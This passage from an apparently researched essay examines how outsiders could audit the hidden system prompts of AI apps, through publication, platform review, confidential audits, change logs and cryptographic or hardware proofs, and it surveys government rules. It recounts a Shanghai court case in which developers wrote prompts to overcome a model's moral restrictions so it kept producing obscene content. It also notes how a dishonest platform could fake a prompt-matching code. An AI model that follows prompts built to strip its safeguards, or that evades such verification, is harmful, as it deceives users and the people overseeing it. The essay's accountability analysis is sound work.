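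The review warns of a "compliance illusion", in which a prompt looks fine but the system doesn't behave as the prompt suggests. For example, deleting the line about the partner chain would not help the travel assistant's customers if the booking service still listed partner hotels first.

Neumann and colleagues conclude that disclosure should be a starting point. They recommend combining it with behavioural tests, version records, and checks on how instructions from the model provider, platform and developer interact. This advice is sensible, but it still requires someone outside the company to obtain the system prompts.

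### Four ways to arrange access

| Arrangement | Who reads the prompt | What they can verify | What stays secret | Third-party apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Anyone | What the text says, but not that the app uses it | Nothing in the published text | Only if the developer chooses |
| Review by the platform | The platform's staff or software | What the text says and that the app uses it | The prompt, and usually the reasons for a decision | Yes, in app stores |
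| Confidential audit | An independent auditor | What the submitted text says | The prompt, but not the certificate | Yes, as proposed |
| Controlled signals or logs | Nobody outside the company | Selected events, such as a change of prompt | The prompt and most other details | Yes, as proposed |

Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its Claude web and mobile apps, and xAI keeps prompts for Grok in a public GitHub repository. A dated history is especially useful to auditors. Neumann, Pi and Singh found that Anthropic's prompts changed within months from allowing some sexual or violent themes in creative writing to ruling out graphic content.

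They also traced a week of changes to Grok's prompt in July 2025. That month, Grok adopted racist personas and xAI blamed "unauthorized changes" to the prompt. On 9 July, xAI removed a line that encouraged politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and on 12 July it added a similar line. On 15 July it added an instruction not to base answers on the stated beliefs of Elon Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. An auditor could build a test app from each version and compare the answers. However, the repository is xAI's own account of what it runs, so someone would still have to check that it is complete.

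Both companies publish prompts for their own products. A developer who builds a travel assistant on Claude writes a separate prompt, which Anthropic's page does not cover. Neumann, Pi and Singh cite Microsoft workshop material that suggests developers tell a model to decline requests for its instructions because they are "confidential and permanent".

Review by the platform is the most practical arrangement for store apps. The platform already stores the instructions and gives them to the model, so it does not have to ask the developer for a copy or check that the copy is current. But it has a commercial interest in a large and popular store, and it does not have to explain its decisions. Of the GPTs that Hou and colleagues reported, 1,643 later disappeared, but outsiders could not tell which findings OpenAI had confirmed. An app that runs on its developer's own website may have no store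 to review it.

Lin and colleagues propose that developers confidentially submit their prompts to independent auditors before launch. The auditors would apply standard criteria on manipulation, conflicts of interest, safeguards and fairness. Prompts that met the standard could earn a public certificate, and developers whose prompts failed would get a detailed report and advice on how to fix them.

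An auditor would find the travel assistant's rule about the partner chain within minutes. But the proposal is only an outline, and it leaves open who would pay, whether developers would have to take part, and what would happen when they edited a certified prompt. If the scheme were voluntary, the developers with the most to hide would probably stay out. A missing certificate might then be a useful warning, but only once most honest developers had certificates.

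The fourth arrangement gives researchers information about an app without showing them the prompt. In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that outsiders with only black-box access cannot keep the records needed to investigate an incident. They ask cloud providers to offer controlled interfaces that give "minimal yet sufficient" signals without revealing how the model works. They also want companies to log an approval for every change to a system prompt.

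Suppose such a log shows that the travel assistant's prompt changed on 3 March, and a researcher's weekly tests show that the partner chain began to dominate on 4 March. That would be strong evidence that the change mattered, even though the researcher never saw the new line. If the line had been there since launch, the log would show no change. Zhang, Wang and colleagues designed their scheme mainly to detect attacks on an app, and an approval record is of little use against a developer who approved the harmful instruction.

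### Proving which prompt is running

A developer could delete the line about the partner chain before a confidential audit and restore it the next day. Statistical tests of the app's answers might not detect a rule that few questions trigger. It would be better if the company running the app could prove which system prompt it uses.

A simple method would use a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short code. Changing even one character of the text produces a different code. The auditor and the platform would each calculate:

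code = hash(system prompt + random secret)

The auditor would calculate a code from the approved prompt and a random secret, and the platform would do the same with the prompt in operation, using the same secret. Matching codes would show that the prompts were identical. The platform could publish its code without revealing the prompt, and the secret would prevent outsiders from checking guesses about the wording. This works well if the platform is honest, but a dishonest one could calculate its code from the approved prompt while running another.

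Other methods are meant to tie the proof to the answers themselves. *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of security for companies that sell access to models, describes TOPLOC, in which the provider records compact codes from the model's internal calculations as it generates an answer. A verifier can use these codes to detect a changed model or prompt, while allowing for the small numerical differences of normal operation. TOPLOC needs the provider's cooperation. Model equality testing is the only method in the review that customers can use on their own to check which model they are getting, and hidden prompts can distort its results.

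A zero-knowledge proof would let a company demonstrate that it had run a calculation correctly without revealing everything that went into it. According to *Trust, but verify* (2025), the best methods needed 13 minutes on an expensive processor to prove one answer from a fairly small model. If the travel assistant handled 100,000 requests a month, proving every answer would take:

100,000 × 13 minutes ≈ 903 days of processing

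That would take about 30 processors running all month. Proving a random sample of 1,000 answers is much more realistic and would take one processor about nine days. The company would have to commit to its answers before learning which ones the auditor had chosen.

Trusted hardware is faster. A secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor, can attest which program it is running while keeping the program and its data confidential, which seems well suited to a secret prompt. However, *Trust, but verify* notes that a company can prove a certain model is running in an enclave without proving that its server uses that model to answer the public. The same doubt applies to a prompt. *VET Your Agent* (2025) compared enclaves, cryptographic proofs and repeated execution by several computers, and concluded that none was sufficient for today's agents that call models through an API.

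The *AEX* proposal is less ambitious and relies on signed records. It distinguishes tampering with a user's request from rewriting that the parties have accepted. A store that adds a developer's prompt to each message could declare this in a signed record. The signature would prove who made the declaration, but not that it was true. An auditor who later found a different prompt would at least have evidence that the declaration was false.

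### What governments ask for

Neumann and colleagues found only eight government or policy documents that deal with system prompts in any substance. The five most relevant to disclosure or testing are below, with the two US documents sharing a row:

| Document | What it asks for | Third-party apps |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14319 (July 2025) and budget office memorandum (December 2025) | Vendors may show prompts to federal agencies as evidence of neutrality | Only those sold to the government |
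| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (July 2025) | Makers of the most advanced models give prompts to evaluation teams | Not covered |
| UK Data and AI Ethics Framework (December 2025) | Public-sector projects document their prompts | Only in public-sector projects |
| Singapore's draft starter kit for safety testing (June 2025) | Developers test how prompts affect an app | Covered, but through testing instead of disclosure |

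The US order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. A vendor can demonstrate neutrality by disclosing its system prompt, but may use specifications, evaluations or other documents instead. Neumann, Pi and Singh write in their survey that some governments require vendors to disclose prompts. The governance review more precisely describes disclosure under the US order as optional.

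The memorandum requires at least general documentation about the model or system, which usually leaves out the prompt. Agencies may ask for more, including what a vendor has added to a model that another company developed, which could cover a third-party app. If a federal agency bought the travel assistant for its staff, it could ask for the prompt's line about the partner chain. But the memorandum is about political neutrality, so an official might not think to look for a commercial bias.

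Neumann and colleagues criticise the memorandum for not requiring anyone to test what a disclosed prompt does. The memorandum mentions prompts in connection with training, a vendor's own controls and third-party changes, but not in its section on evaluating models. An agency could therefore read a reassuring prompt and never check whether the system's answers match it.

The EU code is better in this respect because the people who test the model also get its prompt. The code is a voluntary guide to the duties that the EU's AI Act places on makers of general-purpose models, and the part about prompts applies to models that pose systemic risks. The prompt is part of a "model specification", which also sets out the model's principles, their order of priority and the topics it should refuse. The code does not cover prompts that other developers add, or require a record of versions or a new evaluation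 when a prompt changes. The developer of a travel assistant built on an evaluated model could add any instruction without affecting the model maker's compliance.

None of the eight documents would require an ordinary store app to show its prompt to an outside auditor. Two of them, both from the UK, give advice on attacks against prompts. In another, an Australian agency promises to control changes to its own prompts during a trial that uses language models to assess procurement applications.

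### The Shanghai case

A criminal court can obtain a system prompt that no auditor would see. The Shanghai case that Lin and colleagues cite concerned AlienChat, a third-party companion app that two developers built on a foreign company's language model. According to the Chinese newspaper 扬子晚报's report *国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026), the court of first instance found that the developers had written and modified system prompts to overcome the model's moral restrictions, which allowed it to keep producing obscene content.

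Besides the prompts, the evidence included 12,495 chat segments from 150 randomly chosen paying users. Police experts classified 3,618 of the segments (29%) as obscene, and these involved 141 of the 150 users. The app had 116,000 registered users and had collected 3.63 million yuan in membership fees. Outside testers can rarely get this kind of evidence because it comes from real customers' conversations.

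The developers' lawyers said the prompt changes were meant to make the AI more human and lively, according to 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】內地首宗AI陪聊App涉黃案二審未宣判* (2026), a Hong Kong news report. The court decided that the developers had designed and "optimised" the app to produce obscene content and had substantial control over its output. A prompt does not always show what its author wanted, but here the chat records made the innocent explanation much harder to believe.

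In September 2025 the court sentenced one of the two to four years in prison and the other to 18 months for producing obscene material for profit. On 3 December 2026 an appeal court changed the offence to producing and disseminating such material but kept the sentences. IT之家's *国内首起 AI 开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判* identifies the finding about the prompts as a major reason for the original charge of "producing". The press reports on the appeal do not show how much weight the appeal court gave that finding.

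Lin and colleagues, who wrote before the appeal verdict, read the case too broadly when they take it to mean that legal responsibility lies with whoever controls the prompt. The developers also promoted popular characters, rewarded the users who created them and charged for access, and the material was illegal under Chinese law in any case. The judgment does not create a duty to disclose prompts, and it gives little guidance on an instruction that is merely unfair to customers. The investigation began because users complained. El País' *China abre la vía judicial para castigar a los creadores* (2026) reports that some said the app often steered conversations towards explicit sexual descriptions. The prompts and chat records then helped prove the case.

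### Developers' objections

Developers' strongest objection to publishing their prompts is that competitors could copy them. *PromptKeeper* (2024) argues that a prompt can be worth more to a company than the model, since competitors can often use the same model. Rivals can already extract many prompts by questioning an app, but that alone doesn't justify requiring developers to hand them over. A confidential audit largely answers the objection, provided that auditors face penalties for leaks and do not work for competitors.

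It also addresses most of the concern about attacks, because attackers would not see the text. However, an auditor holding thousands of prompts would be a new and attractive target for thieves. Developers could reduce this risk by keeping secrets such as passwords out of their prompts and enforcing important rules outside the model, as OWASP and *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) both advise. Developers who did this would have much less to fear even if their prompts were published.

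Cost is the problem that confidential audits address least. Publishing a prompt costs a small developer almost nothing, while an expert audit takes skilled people's time. Lin and colleagues needed six trained annotators and three experts for 88 prompts, and Hou and colleagues collected more than 660,000 GPTs. Many developers also edit their prompts often, and each edit could make a certificate out of date.

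Auditors could limit the work by starting with apps that have many users or give medical, legal or financial advice, the areas that survey participants mentioned. In *Do No Harm?*, about 86% of medical GPTs had fewer than 100 conversations, so even a low usage threshold would exempt most hobbyists. Software could compare each new version with the approved one and send a person only meaningful changes, such as a new line about a partner chain but not a corrected typo.
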